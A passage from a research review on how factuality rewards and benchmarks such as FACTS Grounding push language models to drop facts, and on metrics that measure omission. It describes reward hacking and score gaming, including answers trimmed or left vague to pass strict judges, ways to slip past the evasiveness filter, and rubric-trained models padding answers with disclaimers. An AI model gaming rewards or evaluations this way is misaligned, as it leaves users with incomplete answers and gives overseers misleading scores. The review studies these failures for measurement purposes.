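The first was a penalty for thin answers, which was already part of the reward behind the results above. A language model judged how rich each answer was. A bare answer lost 0.2, one with some additional information lost 0.1 and a comprehensive one lost nothing. A comprehensive answer therefore earns a higher reward on average only if its chance of being flawless is less than 20 percentage points below the bare answer's. If each claim is 90% likely to be right, going from three claims to 20 lowers that chance by far more than 20 points. The penalty may have helped, but the number of claims still fell by half on FACTS Grounding.

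The second was a bonus for answers that a judge found more informative than the untrained model's. It did not noticeably increase the number of claims, and a model can receive this kind of bonus without becoming more informative. The judge was told to ignore accuracy, but the researchers suspect that it kept choosing the trained model's shorter answers because the untrained model's contained so many errors.

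The third method was a bonus based on the number of claims in the answer, divided by the number in the untrained model's answer and capped at 1. Answers did get longer late in training, but accuracy was the lowest of the three methods on all three tests. The bonus counts false claims as well as true ones. An answer with one error has already lost the accuracy reward, so adding more doubtful claims doesn't lower the reward further and can still earn the bonus.

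Replacing the all-or-nothing score with the share of supported claims slightly improved accuracy per claim but did little to raise the share of flawless answers.

In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang and colleagues added detail and relevance terms, similar to Meta's, to the all-or-nothing reward. On FACTS Grounding, this raised Qwen's coverage of key points from 46% to 58%, still below the original 65%. The other model's coverage fell further, from 47% to 37%.

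### Omitting what the model doesn't know

A model is right to leave out a fact it would have to guess. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models learn how to handle such cases from the training examples they know least about. If those examples contain confident details, the model learns to produce such details whether it knows them or not. Leaving the unfamiliar details out of the examples should lead the model to write shorter answers with fewer errors.

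They illustrate this prediction with biographies but tested the underlying idea on short trivia questions. First they had an untuned Llama 2 model answer each question 12 times, and called the question unfamiliar if more than six answers were wrong. Then they trained three versions:

- The version trained on correct answers to every question gave more and more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar.
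- The version trained to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions did so increasingly as familiarity fell.
- The version trained on the same number of "I don't know" labels, assigned at random, declined about equally often at every level of familiarity.

The third version shows that teaching a model to decline isn't enough. It has to see refusals paired with questions it can't answer.

Kang and colleagues used reinforcement learning for biographies and plot summaries because it would be difficult to write training examples that omit exactly what the model doesn't know. Their reward gave 2 points for each correct fact and took away 3 for each wrong one, so stating a fact raises the expected reward only if it is more than 60% likely to be right. A separate model, trained to give low scores to unfamiliar material, estimated which facts were correct. The resulting summarizer stated at least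 as many true facts as the supervised version and far fewer false ones.

In one example, the supervised version got the setting and cast details of the film *The Whales of August* wrong. The new version wrote only that the film is about two elderly sisters living together in Maine. The new version's answers became less detailed as the subject became less familiar, as would be expected if it left out details because it didn't know them.

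### How to tell missing knowledge from dropped facts

The same sampling method could show whether a model trained on an all-or-nothing reward is leaving out facts it knows:

1. Collect the correct claims that the untrained model includes in its answers and the trained model leaves out.
2. Turn each claim into a direct question, and have both models answer it a dozen times without the option to decline.
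3. If the untrained model is usually wrong, its original claim was probably a lucky guess. If both models are usually right, training has taught the model to leave out a fact it knows. If only the untrained model is right, training has damaged its knowledge.

If people marked which omitted facts a reader needs, researchers could separate harmful omissions from useful trimming. Chen and colleagues' forced-answer test is a simple version of this experiment for short questions, but their biography counts don't track individual facts.

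Many facts would fall between known and unknown. Suppose a model gets a date right 11 times out of 12. Stating the date gains about 1.6 points in expectation under Kang and colleagues' reward. Under an all-or-nothing reward, adding it to an otherwise correct answer lowers the expected reward by 8%, and only the KL penalty favors keeping it.

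## Google's leaderboard filter for answers that say too little

FACTS Grounding, the public benchmark on which Wang and colleagues' models lost around half of their correct claims, also gives all-or-nothing verdicts, so developers who want a high rank on its leaderboard have a reason to make answers shorter. The benchmark's designers at Google anticipated this and added a filter to disqualify answers that don't address the request. In the benchmark's first version, the filter lowered models' average scores by 0.4 to 2.9 points and swapped the top two models. But it disqualifies an answer only if three judge models all reject it, and in the designers' test each judge missed most of the answers it should have rejected.

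### Two checks for every answer

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, for which people wrote 1,719 requests about documents from the web, including medical, legal and financial texts. The documents average 2,500 tokens and can be as long as 32,000. Each prompt tells the model to use only the document. Google published 860 of the prompts and kept the rest private, which makes it harder for developers to train on the test.

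The scoring works as follows:

1. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each judge whether the prompt and document support the answer. One unsupported claim makes the whole answer inaccurate.
2. The same three models, with a different prompt, judge whether the answer follows the user's instructions. Each reports no issues, minor issues or major issues. If all three report major issues, the answer is ineligible and counts as inaccurate, even if everything in it is true.
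3. The final score is the percentage of answers that pass both checks, averaged over the three grounding judges.

Jacovi and colleagues give an example of the problem in which a user asks for a summary of the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy from a research report. The answer says wind energy is good because it is renewable and clean, then adds that "it has some challenges too", but leaves out specifics such as cost, geographic limits and harm to wildlife.

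Another user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the answer is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." Almost any report that explains the fall would entail this sentence, so it should pass the grounding check, but it gives the user no information that wasn't in the question.

The grounding check can also favor answers like these. The prompt for Gemini and GPT-4o exempts sentences that don't need factual support, such as "opinions, greetings, questions, disclaimers", so these two judges would have no reason to reject an answer that consists only of disclaimers. Claude's prompt has no such exemption. If only Claude rejected the answer, the answer would still get two thirds of full credit, unless the filter disqualified it.

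### The effect on the rankings

Jacovi and colleagues published scores with and without the filter.

| Model | Without filter | With filter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85.8 | 82.9 | −2.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 85.6 | 83.6 | −2.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.7 | 80.0 | −2.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.2 | 79.4 | −2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 79.8 | 78.8 | −1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 75.3 | 74.2 | −1.1 |
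| GPT-4o mini | 72.2 | 71.0 | −1.2 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 62.5 | 62.0 | −0.5 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 62.1 | 61.7 | −0.4 |

The paper describes the reduction as 1% to 5%, which is somewhat more than these averages show. Individual judges' scores varied more. On the private prompts, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost about six points in both Gemini's and GPT-4o's scoring.

Gemini 1.5 Flash dropped from first place to second, but its lead had been only 0.2 points, and the margins of error are nearly two points either way. The filter lowered its score by 0.9 points more than it lowered the new leader's. That difference, about 15 answers out of 1,719, is too small to show that one model is more evasive than the other.

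The four models with the highest initial scores lost at least 2.0 points each, while the other five lost at most 1.2. This is partly because disqualifying an answer lowers the score only if the answer had passed the grounding check, and weaker models pass it less often. That can't explain the whole gap, because o1-preview's initial score was about 72% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's, yet it lost only a seventh as many points. Evasive answers may therefore have contributed slightly to the top scores. But the pattern is weak with only nine models, and the filter can also reject an informative answer for ignoring another instruction, such as a required format.

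### How many evasive answers get through

Jacovi and colleagues tested the filter's judges on 450 human-labeled answers. They report false negative rates of 62.7% for Claude, 74.0% for Gemini and 80.7% for GPT-4o, but don't say which answers count as positive. The published percentages match a test set of 150 positive and 300 negative answers.

If "positive" meant eligible, each judge would have wrongly rejected at least 62.7% of the eligible answers. Even with as little overlap as possible, all three would have rejected the same 17% of them. A filter that strict would have cut most leaderboard scores by ten points or more, and no average fell by more than 2.9. "Positive" must therefore mean ineligible, which gives the following results:

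| Judge | Ineligible answers missed | Eligible answers wrongly rejected | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94 of 150 | 49 of 300 | 68.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 111 of 150 | 37 of 300 | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o | 121 of 150 | 16 of 300 | 69.6% |

A judge that accepted every answer would have been right 66.7% of the time.

Requiring all three judges to agree makes the filter even weaker. GPT-4o caught only 29 of the 150 ineligible answers, so all three judges can have caught at most 29 (19.3%). If their mistakes were independent, they would have agreed on about three. Judges tend to find the same answers bad, so the true number is probably between three and 29, but Jacovi and colleagues don't report it.

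They chose unanimity to keep the benchmark focused on grounding while "still filtering out the worst quality responses". The wrongly rejected answers in the table support that choice. If 30 of a model's 1,000 answers were evasive, then at the table's rates Claude alone would disqualify about 11 of them and about 158 acceptable answers. The filter's effect on the model's score would mostly reflect Claude's mistakes. Unanimity can wrongly reject at most 5.3% of acceptable answers, and probably far fewer.

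The filter is much more lenient than the launch announcement suggests. According to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024), a successful response has to be "a comprehensive answer to the user request", but in practice an answer passes if one of the three judges considers its faults minor.

It is also hard for the judges to detect missing facts, because the prompts that Jacovi and colleagues selected include the request, the answer and a baseline answer for comparison, but not the document. A judge can recognize that "faced challenges" isn't a reason for a fall in revenue. But if the document gives five reasons and the answer gives two, the judge can detect the omission only if the baseline mentions the others. With the document added, the false negative rates rose to 74.0%, 92.0% and 88.7%, although the judges also rejected fewer acceptable answers.

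By a rough calculation, a vague answer can still score slightly better than a full one. Suppose a model can give five reasons for the fall in revenue, each with an independent 95% chance of passing the grounding check. The full answer passes 77% of the time. If a vague answer always passes the grounding check and the filter catches it 19.3% of the time, it passes 81% of the time. The filter probably catches answers as empty as the revenue example more often than 19.3% of the time. Giving just one or two of the reasons is a safer way to game the score, because the answer looks like a genuine attempt. The shortened answers in Wang and colleagues' experiments, which still made four or five claims on average, would probably pass the filter too.

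### Stricter grounding judges in the second version

In December 2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version of the benchmark with the same prompts. It replaced the three original judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and revised the prompt for the grounding check. The benchmark also became one of four in a larger suite. Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, runs the tests and holds the private prompts, according to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025).

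Cheng and colleagues compared old and new grounding judges on 320 human-rated answers. The error rates below are calculated from their published precision and recall, which imply 252 grounded answers and 68 ungrounded ones.

| Grounding judge | Ungrounded answers accepted | Grounded answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (version 1) | 85% | 1% |
| GPT-4o (version 1) | 71% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (version 1) | 72% | 21% |
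| Gemini 2.5 Flash (version 2) | 51% | 17% |
| GPT-5 (version 2) | 32% | 27% |

The new judges catch many more unsupported claims, and scores are lower. A preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.8% on the original benchmark, according to LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, which lists developers' self-reported results. In the second version, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 69.9%, GPT-5 at 69.6% and Gemini 3 Pro at 69.0%. OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.2%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

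Stricter judges also reject more good answers. If the error rates in the table applied to the leaderboard, a model whose answers were all grounded would score about 78%, close to what GPT-5.2 achieved. A developer whose model scores near that ceiling might raise the score more by making answers shorter and easy to verify than by reducing real errors.

This makes the filter more important, but Cheng and colleagues don't report testing it again. They kept the general approach and the wind-energy and revenue examples, but switched to the two new judges. They publish neither the filter's error rates nor the scores without it. No published figure shows whether GPT-5 is better than GPT-4o at recognizing an evasive answer, though it may well be. Readers also can't tell how much of o3's low score comes from unsupported claims and how much from disqualified answers.

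### Declining to answer from memory

The suite also includes FACTS Parametric, a closed-book test in which a model answers short factual questions without searching the web. The easiest way for a model to avoid errors on this test is to decline to answer. The 2,104 questions cover facts found in Wikipedia, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five open-weight models all failed to answer correctly.

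They report two kinds of accuracy. Overall accuracy is the percentage of all questions that the model answers correctly. Attempted accuracy leaves out the questions it declined. They call the share it declined the "hedging rate", although it measures abstention, not hedged claims. The three are linked:

$$\text{overall accuracy} = \text{attempted accuracy} \times (1 - \text{share declined})$$

The last column of the table is what remains after subtracting correct answers and refusals, so it may include a few answers that the grader couldn't classify.

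| Model | Declined | Attempted accuracy | Overall accuracy | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.4% | 77.6% | 76.4% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.9% | 64.5% | 63.2% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 13.3% | 64.3% | 55.7% | 31% |
| o3 | 1.9% | 58.2% | 57.0% | 41% |
| GPT-5 mini | 67.6% | 49.6% | 16.0% | 16% |
| o4 mini | 10.5% | 22.9% | 20.4% | 69% |

GPT-5 mini ranks seventh of the 15 models by attempted accuracy and fourteenth by overall accuracy. GPT-5.1 declined only 11.3% of the questions and answered 43.2% of all the questions correctly, nearly three times as many as GPT-5 mini. A reader who saw only attempted accuracy would think the two models about equally knowledgeable, because GPT-5.1 scored 48.7% on that measure.

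Ranking models by overall accuracy alone would mislead in the other direction, because it puts o4 mini ahead of GPT-5 mini. Per hundred questions, o4 mini gives four more correct answers than GPT-5 mini but about 53 more wrong ones. A user who can't check the answers would be better off with GPT-5 mini.

The measures reward guessing under different conditions. Overall accuracy, which the main leaderboard uses, counts a refusal the same as a wrong answer, so a guess with any chance of being right raises the expected score. For GPT-5 mini, a guess raises expected attempted accuracy only if it is more than 49.6% likely to be right. Cheng and colleagues also report F1, the harmonic mean of the two accuracies. GPT-5 mini's F1 is 24.2%, and a guess would raise it in expectation if its chance of being right were more than half that, about 12%.

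Reporting both accuracies shows how often a model abstains, but not whether it could have correctly answered the questions it declined. In the suite's search test, which uses different questions and gives the model a search tool, GPT-5 mini declined only 22.5% of the time and had an overall accuracy of 67.9%. This suggests that it declined many closed-book questions because it lacked the information, which would make those refusals appropriate. To find out how many it could have answered, the researchers would have to make it answer every question, as Chen and colleagues did with their model on PopQA.

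Abstention can also distort a comparison when a developer publishes only one score per model. Google disclosed in *Model Evaluation* (2026), a methods note for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, that Claude 4.5 Haiku had "consistently refused to answer" on SimpleQA Verified, another closed-book test. Without that disclosure, readers could easily mistake the refusals for wrong answers.

### Checking for missing facts directly

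Counting refusals can't reveal omissions in longer answers, but another test in the suite, FACTS Multimodal, checks for them in answers to questions about images. Human annotators list the facts a satisfactory answer must contain. A judge model then assesses separately whether an answer covers those facts and whether it contradicts the list, the image or common knowledge. An answer counts as accurate only if it passes both checks.

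The models rank differently on the two results. GPT-5 mini was best at avoiding contradictions, with 65.1% of its answers passing, while Gemini 2.5 Pro came fifth with 58.8%. But Gemini covered the essential facts in 67.7% of its answers, compared with 58.8% for GPT-5 mini. Gemini therefore finished first overall with 46.9%, ahead of GPT-5 mini's 41.5%.

A list of facts also seems to make incomplete answers easier to detect. The image judge caught 82.6% of the answers that people had labeled as missing essential facts, while the best single judge in the original Grounding filter caught 37.3% of ineligible answers. The tasks and judge models differ, so the list may not explain the whole difference. The image judge also failed 36% of the answers that people considered sufficiently complete.

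## Measuring omission against a complete list of facts (2026)

Google's image test needed people to write down the facts that each answer should contain. In 2026, two projects built such lists automatically. In *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, Santillana derived them from Formula 1 timing data. The model with the highest precision in Portuguese covered only 46% of the listed facts and had the lowest F1 score. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer extracted reference facts from outside sources such as web pages and weighted them by importance. On two of their three question sets, the more precise models also tended to cover more of the facts.

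### Why the full list is usually missing

Measuring coverage requires knowing which facts an answer should have stated, and nobody knows this for most questions. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, removed questions such as "What are the top-10 restaurants in Tokyo?" from their benchmark because many different answers would be acceptable. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, consider it practically impossible to identify a definite set of required facts, so they measure coverage against a fixed collection of texts.

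A simpler workaround is to set the same target number of facts for every question. If the target is 40, a complete answer to a question that needs only ten facts scores 0.25, while an answer with 40 facts about a subject that has hundreds of important ones scores 1. Like the detail term in Meta's reward, this method also gives credit for any supported fact.

Asking a judge model what is missing doesn't work well either. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed single facts from clinical notes and tested whether judges scored the damaged note below the intact one. Eight judge designs did so 50% to 63% of the time, where 50% is chance, compared with 79% to 94% for added or altered content. Judges did better when they listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, but the best method caught only 37% of the notes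 with omissions.

The source of the fact list also affects how complete an answer appears. Liu and colleagues pooled verified facts from four models' answers for some questions and took facts from popular Reddit answers for others. GPT-4o covered 77% of the pooled facts and 17% of the Reddit ones. Its own answers had contributed to the pool, but coverage also fell from 67% to 17% for a Mistral model that hadn't contributed. The two lists were for different questions, so the source of the facts may not explain the whole gap.

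Even an imperfect list can reveal that an answer is uninformative. One question was why English wasn't the official language of the United States. Llama 3.1 70B replied that the country had no official language at the federal level, but gave no reason. The answer scored 100% for precision and 34% for coverage.

### Deriving the list from race data

Formula 1 teams decide when a driver should stop for new tires. The driver can stop before a rival to gain time on fresh tires (an undercut) or stay out longer than the rival (an overcut). Santillana used public timing data from 157 races to build 7,253 examples. In each, a model receives the relevant data and has to explain a decision or summarize a race.

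A program derives the list of facts from the same data. For a question about tire strategy, the list contains the number of stops, the lap of each stop, the changes of tire type and the finishing position. For an undercut or overcut, it contains both drivers' pit laps, the type of move, whether it worked and how much time it gained.

The scoring has three steps:

1. A language model reads the explanation and extracts claims of eight types, such as pit laps, tire changes and finishing positions.
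2. A program compares each claim with the data and labels it supported, contradicted or unverifiable. Only supported claims count toward precision.
3. To get coverage, the program counts how many facts on the list have a supported claim.

In one example, gpt-5.4-mini explained a contest between Max Verstappen and George Russell in eight claims. Six were supported, including the laps on which the two drivers stopped, so precision was 0.75. One was contradicted, because the model wrote that Verstappen's move had failed when it had worked. A wrong fact lowers both precision and coverage, whereas an omitted fact lowers only coverage. *XQDT* (2026), a similar metric for text written from data, has the same property.

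### Whether precise models leave more out

Santillana tested six models on 207 examples in English, Spanish and Portuguese.

| Model | English precision | English coverage | English F1 | Portuguese precision | Portuguese coverage | Portuguese F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 0.897 | 0.730 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 |
| grok-4.3 | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.858 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 |
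| gpt-5.5 | 0.861 | 0.528 | 0.654 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 |
| gemini-2.5-pro | 0.824 | 0.469 | 0.598 | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.820 | 0.420 | 0.555 | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.818 | 0.763 | 0.790 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 |

In Portuguese, grok-4.3 ranked first in precision and last in F1, while claude-sonnet-4-6 had the lowest precision and the highest F1. Santillana concludes that precision scores reward abstention and that adding coverage changes which models look best. But grok led gpt-5.5 by only 0.001 in precision and trailed gemini-2.5-pro by only 0.009 in F1. Claude's F1 lead is much more secure, because its coverage was 0.33 higher than any other model's.

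In English, by contrast, Grok had the highest coverage and the highest F1, and Claude, the most precise model, came third for coverage. Across the six models, the rank correlation between precision and coverage is about 0.3 in English, −0.4 in Spanish and −0.5 in Portuguese. (A value of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.) None of these correlations is clearly more than chance, because with only six models that would take a value of about 0.9 in either direction. Without Claude, the negative correlations shrink to 0 in Spanish and about −0.2 in Portuguese.

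The table therefore shows that a model can have high precision and still omit many facts. In Spanish, for example, DeepSeek-V3.2 and gemini-2.5-pro had almost the same precision, 0.841 and 0.845, but DeepSeek covered 72% of the facts and Gemini only 45%. The table does not show that more precise models generally omit more. It also does not show that a training reward caused the omissions, since Santillana tested finished models without examining how developers had trained them.

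The number of supported claims is a poor guide to coverage here. Claude's Portuguese answers averaged about 9.5 supported claims and covered 84% of the facts. Santillana also trained several small models on template sentences that state the listed facts. Their English answers averaged only 5.6 claims but covered 97% of the facts.

### How far to trust the scores

Santillana is the paper's only author and had no human raters check the scores. The automatic checks gave mixed results. A template containing only true statements scored 1.0 for precision, and a version with deliberate errors scored 0.59. A second extractor, built on DeepSeek, ranked the models in the same order as the first. But separate ratings of 120 explanations from gpt-5.5 correlated with the automatic scores at only 0.55.

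The precision figures also vary within the paper. Gemini-2.5-pro has an English precision of 0.824 in the main results but 0.901 in a comparison of extractors, where it ranks highest of five models. The difference is about as large as the gap between the best and worst models in the table above. A hosting service's content filter also blocked 71 of the English examples for grok and DeepSeek. Santillana excluded these examples, so the two models with the highest English coverage were scored on only about two thirds of the set.

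### Asking for every fact

Models might omit facts because the prompt doesn't ask for them. To test this, Santillana gave five of the models an English prompt that asked for every fact the data could support and named the kinds of fact on the list.

| Model | Coverage, normal prompt | Coverage, every-fact prompt | Precision, normal prompt | Precision, every-fact prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
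| gemini-2.5-pro | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| gpt-5.5 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| grok-4.3 | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Average coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and only two models improved. Santillana concludes that the prompt didn't cause the low coverage and that longer answers didn't add the facts that mattered. However, most of the fall comes from grok. The average for the other four models fell from about 0.55 to 0.52. Santillana also describes a loss of precision, but precision rose for four models and stayed the same for grok.

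It is strange for a model to state only a third as many of the listed facts after a prompt has named them, and a scoring failure is one possible explanation. Santillana found that when the extraction service was overloaded, failed extractions could be counted as answers with no claims, which had temporarily reversed a ranking in an earlier run. Such failures would lower coverage but could leave precision unchanged if precision is averaged over claims. Santillana rescored the affected run but doesn't report how many claims each model made under the every-fact prompt, which would help show whether the same problem affected this test.

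### The weather test and other complete lists

Santillana repeated the comparison using forecasts written from 150 US weather records per language. The records give temperature, wind, chance of precipitation and cloud cover. The test included the same models except Claude.

Grok was the most precise in all three languages, at 0.94 to 0.98, but covered only about half of the facts. DeepSeek covered the most in English (0.85) and Spanish (0.73), and gpt-5.4-mini covered the most in Portuguese (0.67), so the most precise model was never the most complete. But the overall relationship between precision and coverage was again inconsistent, with rank correlations of about −0.1, −0.4 and 0.6. In Portuguese, DeepSeek had both the lowest precision and the lowest coverage.

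The same five models averaged nearly equal coverage in both domains, 54% on weather and 55% on Formula 1. Santillana nevertheless calls the effect milder on weather because a weather record has fewer facts to omit.

Omission is also common in other fields where researchers have a full list of facts. In *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (2026), a model wrote case notes from structured facts, and the notes included 56.5% of them. *SciHorizon-GENE* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice gene questions with several correct answers, and precision was almost always higher than coverage.

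### Building a weighted list from outside sources

Race and weather data don't help with most questions that people ask. Jafari and colleagues therefore retrieve documents about each question from a source such as Wikipedia or Google Search. A language model extracts short factual statements from them, and a program merges duplicates. A judge model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance, meaning how directly it helps answer the question, and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. The importance of a fact is

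$$\text{imp} = \alpha\,\frac{\text{relevance}-1}{4} + \beta\,\frac{\text{salience}-1}{4}.$$

Weighted coverage is the total importance of the facts that the answer states, divided by the total importance of all the facts on the list. The main version sets $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1. Suppose the question is what Rosalind Franklin contributed to the discovery of DNA's structure, and the judge gives these ratings:

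| Fact | Relevance | Salience | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her X-ray images gave evidence of a helix | 5 | 5 | 2.00 |
| She did this work at King's College London | 4 | 3 | 1.25 |
| She was born in London | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |

An answer that gives only her workplace and birthplace includes two of the three facts, so its coverage is 0.67 without weights and 0.43 (1.50/3.50) with them. An answer that gives only the X-ray evidence scores 0.33 without weights and 0.57 with them.

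Weighting facts by importance can make serious omissions easier to detect. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) had a model remove the most important information from answers to questions such as which tribe Geronimo belonged to. FActScore stayed at about 83%. Unweighted coverage fell from 28% to 19%, while coverage of the facts labeled vital fell from 52% to 27%.

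Wanner and colleagues leave open where the weights should come from. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of clinical details, the grades barely agreed (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was 0.66 with a detailed written rubric, but that test also used different graders and more items. Jafari and colleagues give their judge only a short definition for each rating, and they define salience as importance for answering the question, which overlaps heavily with relevance.

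Weights could also come from experts' past choices. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) trained a model on doctors' past summaries to find important omissions in new ones. Two clinicians reviewed the ten omissions it ranked highest for each of 25 summaries. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 when a language model judged importance instead. *MAD-Fact* (2025) weights a fact by how many strong models mention it, with the drawback that a fact most models leave out would get little weight.

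### Coverage by model and answer length

Jafari and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on biographies, LongFact, and LongForm, a set of prompts that a language model generated from existing documents. The percentages in the table count every reference fact equally.

| Model | Biographies, precision | Biographies, coverage | LongFact, precision | LongFact, coverage | LongForm, precision | LongForm, coverage |
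|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0 | 5.0 | 35.9 | 30.3 | 22.7 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.0 | 9.9 | 34.4 | 31.8 | 27.7 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.3 | 3.0 | 36.5 | 34.7 | 20.1 | 4.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 9.9 | 4.8 | 35.5 | 37.9 | 20.7 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.3 | 9.1 | 38.6 | 42.6 | 33.4 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 14.1 | 10.9 | 28.6 | 44.4 | 24.5 | 8.3 |

Jafari and colleagues conclude that models do much better on precision than on coverage. This holds for biographies and LongForm, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher coverage than precision. The rank correlation between precision and coverage is about 0.9 for biographies, 0.8 for LongForm and −0.1 for LongFact.

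There was a trade-off between precision and coverage only when answers were very long. On LongFact, Gemini made about 60 claims per answer and GPT-4o mini about 39. Gemini's precision was ten points lower, and its coverage was less than two points higher. Because the reference lists averaged 7.4 facts, Gemini's 21 or so extra claims covered only about a tenth of an additional reference fact per answer. On biographies, where its answers were of ordinary length, Gemini scored higher on both measures.

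In a separate analysis of importance, the models covered the few most important facts better than the full list. This suggests that measuring coverage without weighting facts by importance makes some answers look worse than they are.

The absolute scores are hard to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B's biographies were 8% precise here, but 26% and 36% precise in the two studies of Meta's reward. One likely reason is that this method rejects any claim the retrieved documents don't support. The biography lists averaged 11.4 facts, and even Gemini covered only about one of them. The extraction prompt may be partly responsible, because its instructions are to list specific facts that offer new insights or "something unusual". In the prompt's own example, the source says Adam Brody is an American actor, but the list doesn't include his profession as a separate fact. A correct but basic biography could therefore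 miss most of the listed facts.

### What each list would miss as a training reward

A reward based on the Formula 1 list would give a model no credit for facts outside it. The list for a tire-strategy question doesn't include whether a safety car was on the track, although a safety car slows the other cars and is often the reason for a stop. A model could earn full marks by reciting lap numbers without explaining the decision. It could also invent explanations without penalty, because the extractor ignores claims outside its eight types. In one case, a model said that a driver's teammate was Verstappen and that he had affected the championship. Neither detail was in the data, but the answer had perfect precision.

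Santillana used the list as feedback, although not as a reward. A program identified the wrong claims in gpt-5.4-mini's answer and the facts missing from it, and the model used this feedback to revise the answer. Precision rose from 0.64 to 0.88, but the paper does not report coverage for this test.

A list built from outside sources would work for many more subjects, but its gaps would vary from question to question. If the retrieved documents omit a true and important fact, stating it adds nothing to coverage and lowers precision. The model would learn to repeat what the search results contain, and Dejl and colleagues warn that poor sources could encourage it to include misleading information. With importance weights, the model would also lose little reward for dropping a fact that the judge had underrated.

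Checks of whether an answer covers a known fact can also be inaccurate. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, adapted the method to check one fact at a time and tested it on 80 pairs of summaries, where only one summary in each pair contained the fact. It scored 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. This version had no retrieval or weighting, so the full method might do better.

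It is also hard to find gaps in a list by reviewing it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, had models review lists of acceptable answers. The models noticed wrongly added items six to seven times as often as missing ones. When the researchers used model-written lists as training rewards, accuracy was 1.9 points lower than with a complete list on a simple word task. On a synonym task it was 18.5 points lower, although the dictionary used as the standard was itself incomplete. Those lists defined which answers were acceptable, not which facts an answer should cover, so the loss with a coverage reward might be larger or smaller.

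## Rewards for coverage and the padding they invite

A reward for covering required points removes the reason to say too little, but a model can then raise its score by adding anything that might satisfy one more point. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with such a reward on medical questions. Its answers covered more of the required points but became almost four times as long, and a judge preferred them to the untrained model's answers only 3.1% of the time. When the reward also required each sentence to be necessary and correct, the model kept about three quarters of the added coverage and won 68.0% of the comparisons.

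### How a checklist reward leads to padding

A rubric is a list of points that a good answer should satisfy, each with a weight. A grader model checks the answer against each point, and the reward is the weighted share that it satisfies:

$$\text{coverage}(y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of point $j$, and $s_j$ is 1 if the answer $y$ satisfies it and 0 otherwise. Anything the answer contains beyond the listed points has no effect on this score, whereas the formula for precision doesn't account for omitted facts.

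Rubric items can also forbid things, such as medically incorrect statements, but few do. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) classified about 13,000 items from RubricHub, a large collection of model-written rubrics. Items requiring something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and items requiring something to be absent carried 8.6%. Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong.

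They then trained a Qwen model on these rubrics with a fairly accurate grader. Three judge models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% without it. Without the rubric, they rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Safety disclaimers improved more than any other kind of rubric item, from 25.6% satisfied to 60.4%, probably because advice to see a doctor fits almost any medical answer.

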